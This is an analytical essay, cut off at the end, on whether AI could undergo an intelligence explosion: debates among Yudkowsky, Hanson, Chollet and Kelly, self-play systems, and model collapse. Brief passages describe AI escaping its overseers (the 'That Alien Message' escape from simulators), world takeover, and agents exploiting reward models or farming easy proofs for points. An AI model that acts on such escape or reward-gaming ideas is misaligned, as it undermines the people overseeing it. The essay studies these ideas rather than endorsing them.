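Engelbart's k was low partly because his tools helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting text saves typing, but most of the work in writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%. His team also produced very little of the technology it used. If a group produces 1% of the progress it depends on and becomes 50% more productive, that progress speeds up by only 0.5%.

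An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking would avoid the first of these problems. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that each click of the mouse Engelbart invented had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Evolution shaped the brain, people used their brains to invent the scientific method, that method produced knowledge of steel, and engineers use that knowledge to build a bridge. A change near the start of this chain affects everything after it, but a better mouse comes near the end.

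Hanson was not persuaded. He noted that many innovations had let people deliberately improve things for the first time, and asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Those innovations had very rarely changed the rate of growth.

The two also disagreed about EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote and that Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI in existence. EURISKO used rules of thumb, which it could also apply to the rules themselves. For example, it started with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. It became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to new ones, even though Lenat had stepped in to remove bad rules. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked the kind of abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search.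 Hanson found Lenat's own theory plausible, which was that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much more. That theory led Lenat to build Cyc, an enormous collection of common-sense facts. If Lenat was right, EURISKO stalled because it had too little knowledge of the world, despite having plenty of access to its own workings.

Yudkowsky accepted that the second problem would affect an AI too. A group's improvements compound only through the work it does itself, and a group that buys its chips cannot speed up the chipmaker. He guessed that nobody could have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because no factory at the time could have made more. A machine that could build almost anything from atoms, including copies of itself, might have been enough. He added that such independence is a matter of degree, since a machine might make 99% of its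 own parts and still need somebody else's computer chip.

This concession seems more important than the disagreement about the mouse. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to doubt that a tool company's failure predicts a mind's. But a mind that rewrites itself very well and buys its chips from a factory in Taiwan still depends partly on others, as Engelbart did.

### Chollet's case against the brain in a jar

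François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a similar case about minds in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He accused believers in an intelligence explosion of imagining a "brain in jar" that can become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that he was not aware of any major technical writer in the field, himself included, who had claimed that problem-solving can go on independently of an environment. Neither man defends that claim, but they disagree about how much a mind needs from its surroundings and how quickly it can get it.

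Chollet claims that no intelligence is general. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which averages over all possible problems, and says that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky answers that the actual world has patterns, and he compares three predictors of coin tosses, each more general than the one before. The first is a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which suits one particular coin. The second is Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability from the tosses so far. It suits any coin with a fixed bias, and after a couple of hundred tosses it does almost as well as the first rule on that coin. The third is a person. If the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule at best settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every toss.

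Yudkowsky is right here, and his point is compatible with Chollet's later work. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks. On such a measure, one system can be more general than another.

Chollet's case is stronger when he argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body and a culture. He doubts that a newborn human brain would survive for long in the body of an octopus, and he writes that children who grow up outside human culture never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that children grew up around other people, so natural selection did not favour brains that could develop alone. He grants that any mind needs some experience, but argues that engineers might design one that needs three days' worth instead of three decades'. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program,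 surpassed all human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days.

The logic is sound, but Go is a favourable example because its rules gave the program a perfect copy of its environment, in which it could play millions of games in those three days. Nobody can practise with a body or a society at that speed without already having an accurate simulation of it.

Chollet also argues that the environment limits people more than their brains do. If brains were the limit, he reasons, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that no one else could, and mostly they do not. Yudkowsky objects that human brains are all nearly alike, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a very different mind could do. For example, even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that humans can't.

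He then imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster. They have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that AI might progress only 50 times faster. Let w be the share of the work that consists of waiting for things that do not speed up. Then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/1000)

For a speed-up of 50, w, the share of time spent waiting, has to be about 2%. If w is 20%, the speed-up is just under 5, and if w is 50%, it is just under 2. Chollet went too far when he wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, since thinking takes half of the time even when w is 50%. But his weaker point holds, because a modest amount of waiting can cancel most of the benefit of a much faster mind. Yudkowsky expects faster researchers to choose smaller and quicker experiments, which would reduce w.

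Chollet argues that most human problem-solving ability is outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. He concludes that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI will then build a better one, just as no single person could. Yudkowsky answers that one mind can outdo a large group, as when Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. But Kasparov had learned from chess books and strong opponents all his life, so his win doesn't show that a mind can do without a culture. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because it used no human games, although people wrote its learning method and made its chips.

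Yudkowsky's other answer is that an AI could "eat the Internet". That would give it much of what civilisation has written down, and unlike a person, it could copy this knowledge to its successors. This answer may well defeat Chollet's conclusion about single minds, but only for a mind with access to what society knows. The AI would still lack whatever nobody has written down, such as much of the skill needed to run a chip factory.

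In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, a clip from a 2019 interview on Lex Fridman's AI Podcast, Chollet repeats his view that intelligence is not a property of a brain in isolation, in the way that height is a property of a building. A genius needs to meet a big problem at the right time, and without one Einstein might have stayed a patent clerk. If someone improves one part of a system whose parts depend on each other, another part becomes the bottleneck. In 2025 Chollet co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AI capable of invention. This doesn't suggest that he now expects an intelligence explosion, because in his 2017 essay he already expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI and use it to develop more. It also doesn't show that he still holds every argument in the essay.

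### Whether progress speeds up

Finally, Chollet argues that science already improves itself and yet does not explode. Each discovery helps with the next, and far more people work in science than a century ago. But he thinks physics progressed no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He concludes that bottlenecks and counter-reactions always prevent exponential growth in practice.

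This is false as a general claim, as Yudkowsky says, because the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes Hanson's estimates that it doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every 15 years since industrialisation. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent history of science. He blames bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning.

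The computer scientist Boaz Barak expected to dislike Chollet's essay, but he agreed with parts of it, if not with its title. He accepts that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence on history. But he thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to produce more results. Quantum physics helped people build better computers, which now simulate physics. Barak expects this to continue through better tools rather than through a population of artificial geniuses, which puts him closer to Hanson than to Yudkowsky. He also finds thinking of algorithms as a new species no more helpful than thinking of the weather as a god. These writers can disagree about whether science is speeding up partly because there is no agreed unit for measuring scientific progress.

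The philosopher David Thorstad uses more definite figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). An intelligence explosion requires self-reinforcing growth over a long period, and he thinks the evidence is too weak for such an extraordinary claim. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and one slow step can hold up a whole process. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it, since huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. For example, he cites economists who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

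That example is weaker than it looks. Density doubled about 21 times over the period, so the effort needed for each doubling grew by only about 15% from one to the next (1.15²¹ is about 19). If every doubling also doubled the amount of research that AI systems could do, that amount would grow much faster than the effort needed. But if each doubling increased it by only 10%, the effort needed would grow faster. Thorstad's case therefore depends more on his point about slow returns to computing power than on the number of researchers.

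Yudkowsky has some indirect evidence for high returns. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years, which suggests that each small increase kept bringing a net benefit. However, those ancestors lived in groups and used tools throughout, so this is evidence about brains in the kind of surroundings Chollet considers essential.

### How much one can learn by thinking

In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045. The date is the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, who expects extremely fast progress after that point. Kelly asks what will happen the next day and answers "not much". He uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody will find out how cells age by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, because it does not contain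 the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind does not make a cell divide sooner. Simulations are quicker, but people have to test them against the thing they simulate. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science and ask new questions, and denies only that the results will be instant.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) supports the opposite intuition. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our scale. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, and each change is one bit of a message. After about seven weeks people have received

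32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits

The message is a single picture, and the next one arrives ten years later. By then scientists have narrowed their explanations down to two, and the second picture supports the one in which the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space. They guess at the laws that move these objects, correct them after the third picture, and predict the fifth almost exactly. Eventually they realise that slow and not very bright aliens are simulating their universe. They escape the simulation in three of the aliens' days, which is half a billion years for the people inside.

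Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

The people in the story start with mathematics, computers and statistics that their ancestors developed over thousands of years in a world of their own. The message is also highly repetitive, and the laws behind it are simple. Even so, after ten years of thought they have two leading theories and need a new picture to choose between them. As Yudkowsky notes, one bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Their escape also takes action as well as thought, since they read the aliens' physics papers, send orders to the aliens' laboratories and pay someone to mix the vials.

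The blogger titotal wrote a critical investigation of the claim about the apple in 2023. One can see the difficulty from the size of the effect. With g for the acceleration due to gravity, R for the Earth's radius and c for the speed of light, general relativity differs from Newton's theory near the ground by roughly

gR/c² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is less than one part in a billion, but a picture a thousand pixels high shows the apple's position only to about one part in a thousand, so three frames cannot favour Einstein over Newton. Yudkowsky says only that relativity would be among the hypotheses, perhaps behind Newton's theory. The reasoner could include relativity mainly because it prefers simple laws, with little evidence from the frames.

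Kelly assumes that people have already learned nearly everything they can from the data they have. He writes that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would know nothing new without a particle collider. Einstein's work is a counterexample. In 1915 he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859, and a better mind might have explained it decades earlier with the same telescopes. But astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to test the theory's prediction that the Sun bends starlight.

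Protein folding provides some evidence for both sides. Kelly ridicules a scenario in which an AI solves the protein folding problem in a few hours and orders the proteins by post. DeepMind's program AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of many proteins far faster than a laboratory can determine them, but it learned to do so from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

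Answering some questions requires data that does not exist yet. If everything known about a new drug is compatible both with its being safe and with its damaging the liver after five years, more thought about the same data will not show which is true. For many other problems, the time needed depends on how many experiments have to follow one another. Suppose a cure requires 20 rounds of three months each. Someone who thinks instantly still needs five years, or one year if they choose experiments so well that four rounds are enough. Kelly has good grounds for saying that it won't take one day, and Yudkowsky's story makes the reduction from 20 rounds to four easier to believe. Neither thought experiment helps to estimate the number of rounds for an actual disease.

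### A sealed society of fast minds

Hutter, who defined AIXI, imagines a whole society inside a computer. Its members are software, perhaps scans of human brains at first, and they live in a virtual world like those of online games. They have the body and culture that Chollet demands, though both are virtual. Hutter calls the members insiders and the humans who watch them outsiders.

If the computer stays the same, the insiders can still produce new inventions, art and fashions, but they cannot build a faster computer. Insiders who knew the program that runs their world would not need to search for its fundamental laws of physics, but they would still have to work out what follows from those laws, as chess players do with the rules of chess.

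Suppose someone speeds up the computer. If the minds and their world speed up together, the insiders notice nothing. If only the minds speed up, their world seems to slow down, and they get more thinking done in each virtual day. The outsiders see more and more activity. For a while they can record it and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. Hutter adds that the insiders have good reasons to compress their information, and that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so an outsider might not be able to tell a superintelligent civilisation from noise. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

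The insiders could answer part of this question by playing games against their earlier versions or counting the theorems they had proved. But someone would have to give them a problem from outside and try out their answer to find out whether they had become better at anything the outsiders need, such as curing a disease.

Their speed depends on the outside world too. Hutter repeats an argument that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. If computers double in speed every two years of research, and the researchers themselves run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The total time is

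2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

so after four years the speed would be infinite. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, though not before computers had become vastly faster than today's. Factories prevent it much sooner. The insiders can supply only blueprints, and machines outside have to make the new computers. Suppose that three months of the first two years go on manufacturing, which does not speed up. The doublings then take 24, 13.5, 8.25 and about 5.6 months, and they never take less than three. Computers would still end up 16 times faster every year, at a pace that the factories set. Hutter expects the insiders to design better factories as well, but for that they would need to know how the present ones perform, and would have to stop being sealed in.

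## Systems that learn from what they generate themselves

Hutter's insiders could measure their progress by playing games against their earlier versions. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much this way in 2017, starting from random moves. But researchers have also built loops in which a model learns from its own output and gets worse every round. Neither system received new data from outside, so the difference in outcome must come from something else in the loop.

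### Learning Go from its rules

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. At first these numbers are worthless. Before each move, the program also searches ahead in about 1,600 simulations, using the network's numbers to decide which lines to examine. The search produces its own preferences among the moves, π, which are usually better than p because they take some of the consequences into account. When the game is over, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 or −1. Training then changes the network to reduce

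(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part is small if the network predicted the winner. The second, which sums over the possible moves, is small if the network gave high probabilities to the moves the search favoured. A further small term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and had learned partly from human games. A larger network trained for 40 days and beat a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. During training, a new network replaced the current one in generating training games only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against it. Over that many games, the score between two equal players would typically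 differ from 50% by about 2.5 percentage points through chance, so this match was a much better test than the single deadly game of chess that Mahoney proposed.

AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go both to determine who won each game and to calculate, in every search, exactly which position a move would lead to. The design of its network and its learning method did not change during training, so it became much better at Go without becoming any better at designing ways to learn.

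### What a closed system needs

Schaul considers a system with no inputs or outputs that contains a learning agent. An observer outside judges how well the agent is doing but cannot send the verdict back in. The agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a score or a critic. Schaul argues that it can master any capability the observer wants under three conditions:

- The feedback is informative enough and stays aligned with what the observer wants.
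- The agent's experience is broad enough to cover what the observer cares about.
- The agent has enough capacity, time and computing power.

Isolation puts feedback and coverage at risk. It need not affect capacity, because a sealed system can be as large as its builders can afford. Schaul treats limited capacity as a practical problem that more computing power may remove.

A closed system cannot correct its own feedback. An agent that keeps losing because of a bad habit can drop the habit, but if the scoring rule is wrong, practice will not reveal the error. Even with correct feedback, the agent may never try the behaviour that would earn the best score. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly from self-play, had this problem despite playing far above human level. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a much weaker program to beat it with an encircling strategy that strong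 players would not normally use, and a human amateur later won with the same strategy.

Schaul thinks feedback is harder to provide for language than for games. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but a likely continuation need not be a useful answer. Human ratings capture what people want, but a system that needs them is not closed. Its builders could instead include a reward model, a network that predicts the ratings, but the agent may learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Schaul concludes that no current way of training language models provides sufficient feedback for a closed system.

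Schaul proposes letting the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. No single game has to be perfectly aligned if games that prove harmful can be dropped. But choosing the games then requires feedback too, and Schaul leaves open where that feedback would come from.

The difficulty remains even with a perfect checker. In Schaul's example, an agent earns points for verified proofs, and the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The agent could collect points indefinitely by finding new, valid proofs of Pythagoras's theorem without getting any closer to proving the hypothesis.

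Schaul's conditions are partly true by definition, since one can always blame a failure on feedback that was not aligned "enough" or experience that was not broad "enough". They are still useful for finding out why a particular loop works or fails.

### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models. One model both proposes and solves programming tasks, while Python checks the tasks and the answers. Each task consists of a program, an input and the program's output for that input. For example, if the program adds up the squares of the numbers in a list and the input is [1, 2, 3], Python calculates the output, 14. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

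The model also receives a reward for proposing good tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction r of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is 1 − r, or zero if it never or always solves the task. For example, the reward is 0.875 for a task that it solves one time in eight.

Although all the tasks were about code, the average mathematics score of a seven-billion-parameter model rose by 10.9 points, and that of a version already specialised in code rose by 15.2. Averaged over coding and mathematics, the system scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on human-written problems in those subjects. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion.

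The "zero" in the paper's title refers only to the training tasks. Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen models, which had already been trained on huge amounts of human text and code, and used Python to check every answer. The models may already have had some of the mathematical ability, and practice on code may have made it more reliable.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, does not use Python. A language model writes questions and answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer, including its mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right. A majority of nine attempts is then right 73% of the time. But if each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 27% of the time.

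*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that R-Zero improves at first but deteriorates after three or four rounds. During this process, the proportion of its majority answers that are correct falls from 79% to 63%, probably because its questions get harder. In Schaul's terms, the feedback becomes less aligned as the agent comes to depend on it more.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a system that generates its own training questions but can look things up with a search engine. The question-writer and the solver start as copies of the same language model and receive no human-written questions or answers. As the solver improves, the question-writer gets less reward for easy questions, which pushes it towards questions that take several searches to answer.

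### Self-play with and without documents

Liu and colleagues tested how much outside text helps. In their system, one model acts as both a Challenger, which reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and a Reasoner, which has to answer without seeing the document. The Challenger therefore has information that the Reasoner lacks, and the document provides a check on the answer.

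One document gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter, with the answer copied from the text. Later it generated one about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The Reasoner had to use the moon's size and distance and the star's size to calculate how far away the star was. The correct answer matched the distance to the Sun in the document.

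The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions that the Reasoner answers correctly half the time. In tests, later Challengers reduced an earlier Reasoner's success rate from 55% to 35%, and later Reasoners answered 85% of an earlier Challenger's questions correctly, up from 55%.

Liu and colleagues trained four base models with 20,000 documents and ran the methods they compared against themselves. The scores are average percentages on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The fifth column shows the scores when a larger model writes all the questions and does not itself learn.

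| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger question-writer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best with every model, but R-Zero, which had neither documents nor Python, gained between 3.3 and 9.4 points. Liu and colleagues write that models without outside grounding "inevitably plateau or collapse", which is stronger than these results support. A model can improve for a while using only what it learned before the loop began.

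A direct comparison supports the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents from their system, the smaller Qwen model's score fell from 43.9% to 40.7%, but it kept about 60% of its improvement over the base model. The reward for writing questions mattered at least as much. With the documents in place, replacing the Challenger's reward with the one from Absolute Zero lowered the score from 44.9% to 40.7%.

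The model's gains depended on the subject of the documents, which is the strongest sign that it learned something from them. With mathematical documents alone, it averaged 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning. With general documents alone, it averaged 44.4% in mathematics and 37.0% in general reasoning. A loop that only made existing knowledge more reliable would not obviously produce this difference, although the documents also determined which skills the model practised.

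### Models trained on their own output

AlphaGo Zero learned from its search and from the results of its games, signals that a model lacks if it only imitates its own output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiments on such imitation in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models lost rare content first and gradually produced more nonsense, a decline researchers call model collapse. Given the beginning of a passage on medieval church architecture, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

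A model that writes only "red" and "blue" shows how learning from generated text can reduce variety. Suppose the first model uses each word half the time and writes 100 words. The next model copies the proportions in that sample, which might be 54 and 46, and writes 100 words of its own. Each later model does the same with the sample before it, and nothing pulls the proportions back to equality. The chance that two randomly chosen words differ starts at 50% and falls on average by 1% of its current value each round, so it halves in about 69 rounds. Eventually one word disappears, and no later model can recover it. Rare words disappear much sooner, because a word that makes up 1% of the text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100.

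Larger samples slow the loss of diversity. With a million words per round, the same loss would take almost 700,000 rounds. Real models also make errors that larger samples do not remove, so this calculation covers only one cause of collapse.

Shumailov and colleagues found that performance fell much less if they kept a tenth of the original data in every round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) went further and kept everything, adding each model's output to the original data instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model, fitting a line to noisy data, they calculated the error that sampling causes. If new output replaces the old data, this error after n rounds is n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds

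1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its size after the first round. They saw the same contrast in experiments with language models and with models that generate molecules and images. Part of the benefit comes from the training set growing every round, which also makes training more expensive. But text that people have already written does not disappear when a model generates more, so accumulation is closer to what developers would actually do.

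### How much outside data is enough

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) claimed to prove that collapse is inevitable if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. The argument is more limited in the revised version, which has two co-authors and is titled *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

Let P be the true distribution of the data, meaning the probability of each possible text, and let Qₜ be the model's distribution after t steps. The next training set takes a share αₜ from the world and the rest from the model:

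αₜ P + (1 − αₜ) Qₜ

If the next model reproduces this mixture exactly and αₜ is 0, then Qₜ₊₁ is the same as Qₜ. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a model that perfectly copies its own distribution does not improve. By the same calculation, it does not get worse either, so collapse comes from imperfect copying.

If αₜ is above 0, each step removes that share of the remaining error:

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P)

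The part of the original error left after t steps is therefore the product

(1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁)

The table compares four supplies of outside data, counting steps from t = 0. The last column adds an assumption from the earlier version of the paper, that each step also introduces a random error of typical size 1 in the model's average.

| Outside share at step t | Error left after 20 steps | Error left eventually | Typical random drift after 100 steps |
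|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0% | 2.3 |
| 1/(t + 2) | 5% | 0% | 5.8 |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 52% | 50% | 9.7 |

An outside-data share of 1/(t + 2) shrinks towards zero but still removes all the original error, because the total amount of outside data grows without limit. With a share of 1/(t + 2)², the total is only about 0.64 of one training set, and half of the error remains for ever. Whether the model stays wrong therefore depends on whether the shares add up to a finite total, not just on whether they approach zero.

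This corrects the earlier version's central claim about the original error, but the last column shows that the earlier worry about random errors was partly justified. With an outside data share of 1/(t + 2), the drift keeps growing, though more slowly than with no outside data. With a constant share of 0.1, it levels off at 2.3. If the outside share is shrinking, the random errors must shrink too to prevent drift, for example because each training set is larger than the last.

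The formula also assumes that each model learns only from outside data and the latest model's output. If developers instead keep one batch of original data and add an equal batch from every model, the original data again make up 1/(t + 2) of the total, but the old models' mistakes stay in the pool. By the same kind of calculation, the error falls to half its original size after the first step and never shrinks further. So keeping old data can stop a decline without producing further improvement.

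Zenil and colleagues also withdrew their claim that language models cannot produce truly new knowledge. In the earlier version, they classed the models as analytic engines, borrowing Immanuel Kant's distinction between analytic judgements, which spell out what a concept already contains, and synthetic ones, which add something to it. In the revised version, they call Kant's distinction only an analogy and no longer deny that a neural network can generate a novel proposition. They now ask whether a proposed law or design survives a test whose outcome the model's present beliefs do not determine.

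### Selecting the output

Developers seldom train a model on everything it writes. They keep the answers that pass a test, as in Absolute Zero, where Python rejects wrong ones. Zenil and colleagues describe any such selection as a weight w(x) for each example x. If the unselected examples follow the distribution P, the model learns from

P_w(x) = w(x) P(x) / Z

where Z is the average weight, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A model that copies P_w perfectly can be much better than one that copies P, but the improvement comes from w. Training only reproduces what the selection has already achieved.

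Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and a checker rejects three-quarters of the wrong ones. It accepts the other wrong answers because they contain a mistake it cannot detect. Out of 100 answers, 60 right and 10 wrong ones remain, so the next model, trained on these, is right 60/70 of the time, or about 86%. The undetected mistake has grown from 10% of the answers to 14%. The checker then has nothing left to reject, so further rounds change nothing.

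Zenil and colleagues use the divergence between P_w and P to measure how far the selection has moved the data. Here the divergence is log₂(1/0.7), or about half a bit per accepted answer, in the first round and zero in every later one. They note that it does not measure the quality of the selection or the human work behind it. A checker that rejected correct answers could produce an equally large divergence.

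In his earlier version, Zenil acknowledged that AlphaZero improved without outside data but attributed this to a perfect verifier, which he thought open-ended subjects lack. He expected a learned verifier to collapse along with the model. That conclusion may be too drastic, because an imperfect checker can still produce a large improvement before its blind spots become the limit, as in the example of the 100 answers. But a checker that learns from the same model may share that model's mistakes from the start, and R-Zero's majority vote is close to this case.

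The earlier version also assumed that a system independent of people must be independent of outside data. Zenil and colleagues separate the two, because a loop is closed when it lacks independent evidence and tests. If hundreds of people at a company collect a model's answers and another copy of the model grades them, the loop is nearly closed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop was partly open because its benchmark came from real software.

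### What computation can add

Information theory seems to rule out much of this improvement. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that a system has about it, and Y anything that the system produces from X without looking at the world again. The data-processing inequality states that

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another on average, in bits. No summary, translation or training run can make Y reveal more about W than X did.

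Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports how it landed. The report contains about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If a language model wrote a thousand paraphrases of the report, together they would still contain about 0.53 bits. A second model that treated the paraphrases as reports from a thousand independent witnesses would become almost certain how the coin had landed, but it would still be wrong one time in ten.

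Zenil's earlier version used the inequality to argue that no growth in intelligence is possible in a closed loop. It also proposed that a search for short programs that could have generated the data would escape the inequality. The second claim does not follow because such a search also processes data, so the inequality applies to it too. The first does not follow because much of what makes a system more capable is not information about an unobserved fact in the world. The number 8,051 already determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so in this theory the factors add no information to the number, but someone who needs them still has to find them.

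*From Entropy to Epiplexity* raises the same puzzle about AlphaZero. A short program and the rules of chess determine everything the system will learn, yet the trained network has megabytes of weights. The explanation is that both classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, so they ignore the computation needed to get from the rules to the trained network. For any other observer, that computation takes thousands of hours. This also explains why Mahoney's bound on sealed programs is compatible with AlphaZero's progress.

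The paper defines a measure for observers with limited time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure this observer can learn from the data. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer.

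A million fair coin flips have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can treat all outcomes as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost no entropy or epiplexity. A good pseudorandom generator can turn a secret 256-bit key into a million binary digits. By Shannon's measure the digits contain 256 bits of information, but they look like a million coin flips to an observer who lacks the time to find the key. The deterministic calculation has created randomness for that observer but nothing worth learning.

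Other calculations create structure. The researchers tested this with rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule that takes only eight bits to write down determines a cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Language models received random starting rows and had to predict the rows 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned almost at once. They made no progress with rule 30, because the result was effectively random for them. With rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was much higher. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, so a model can learn about these patterns instead of calculating every step.

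When the model had enough computing power to work through the intermediate rows one by one, its epiplexity dropped abruptly. It had probably learned the short rule, which made the long list of shortcuts unnecessary. AlphaZero's weights may serve a similar purpose to those shortcuts, since they let it judge a position without examining every continuation. A computer with unlimited power could judge any position from the rules alone.

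A system can therefore generate useful training material from what it already has, as long as working out the consequences takes more computation than the learner can spend each time it needs an answer. The paper suggests avoiding transformations that are easy to reverse, because they leave the learner little to work out. But epiplexity measures how much structure a learner acquires, whether or not that structure helps with a given task. In a chess experiment, models learned from records of the same games, with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the final position first gave higher epiplexity, because the model had to infer the moves that led to it. After further training, the models that learned from this order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

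## AI research done by AI inside a laboratory

The AI companies of 2026 are the closest existing thing to a self-improving system. Their models write much of the code that trains the next models and generate some of the training data. No single program in these companies rewrites itself, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as each cycle adds to the capacity for the next.

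These companies do not make their own chips, so their improvement loop leaves out much of the physical economy. But it is open to experiments, staff and users. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training text contained fewer near-duplicate pages. Something crosses the company's boundary at every step from this idea to a better model:

- **Idea:** The researcher, or a model, draws on published papers and on users' complaints about the present model.
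- **Experiment:** Agents write a filter and train small models with and without it, on chips and electricity that other companies produced.
- **Training run:** The next large model learns from the filtered text. This takes many more chips, text that people wrote, and often data from specialised suppliers.
- **Evaluation:** The company runs tests, some of which outsiders wrote, and its staff review the results.
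- **Release:** Users pay for the model, and their money and that of investors buys chips for the next cycle.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a feedback loop in software from loops that also run through hardware and the physical economy. According to the software-only argument, the software loop could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which then find still better algorithms.

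Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as an equation:

rate of improvement in A = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

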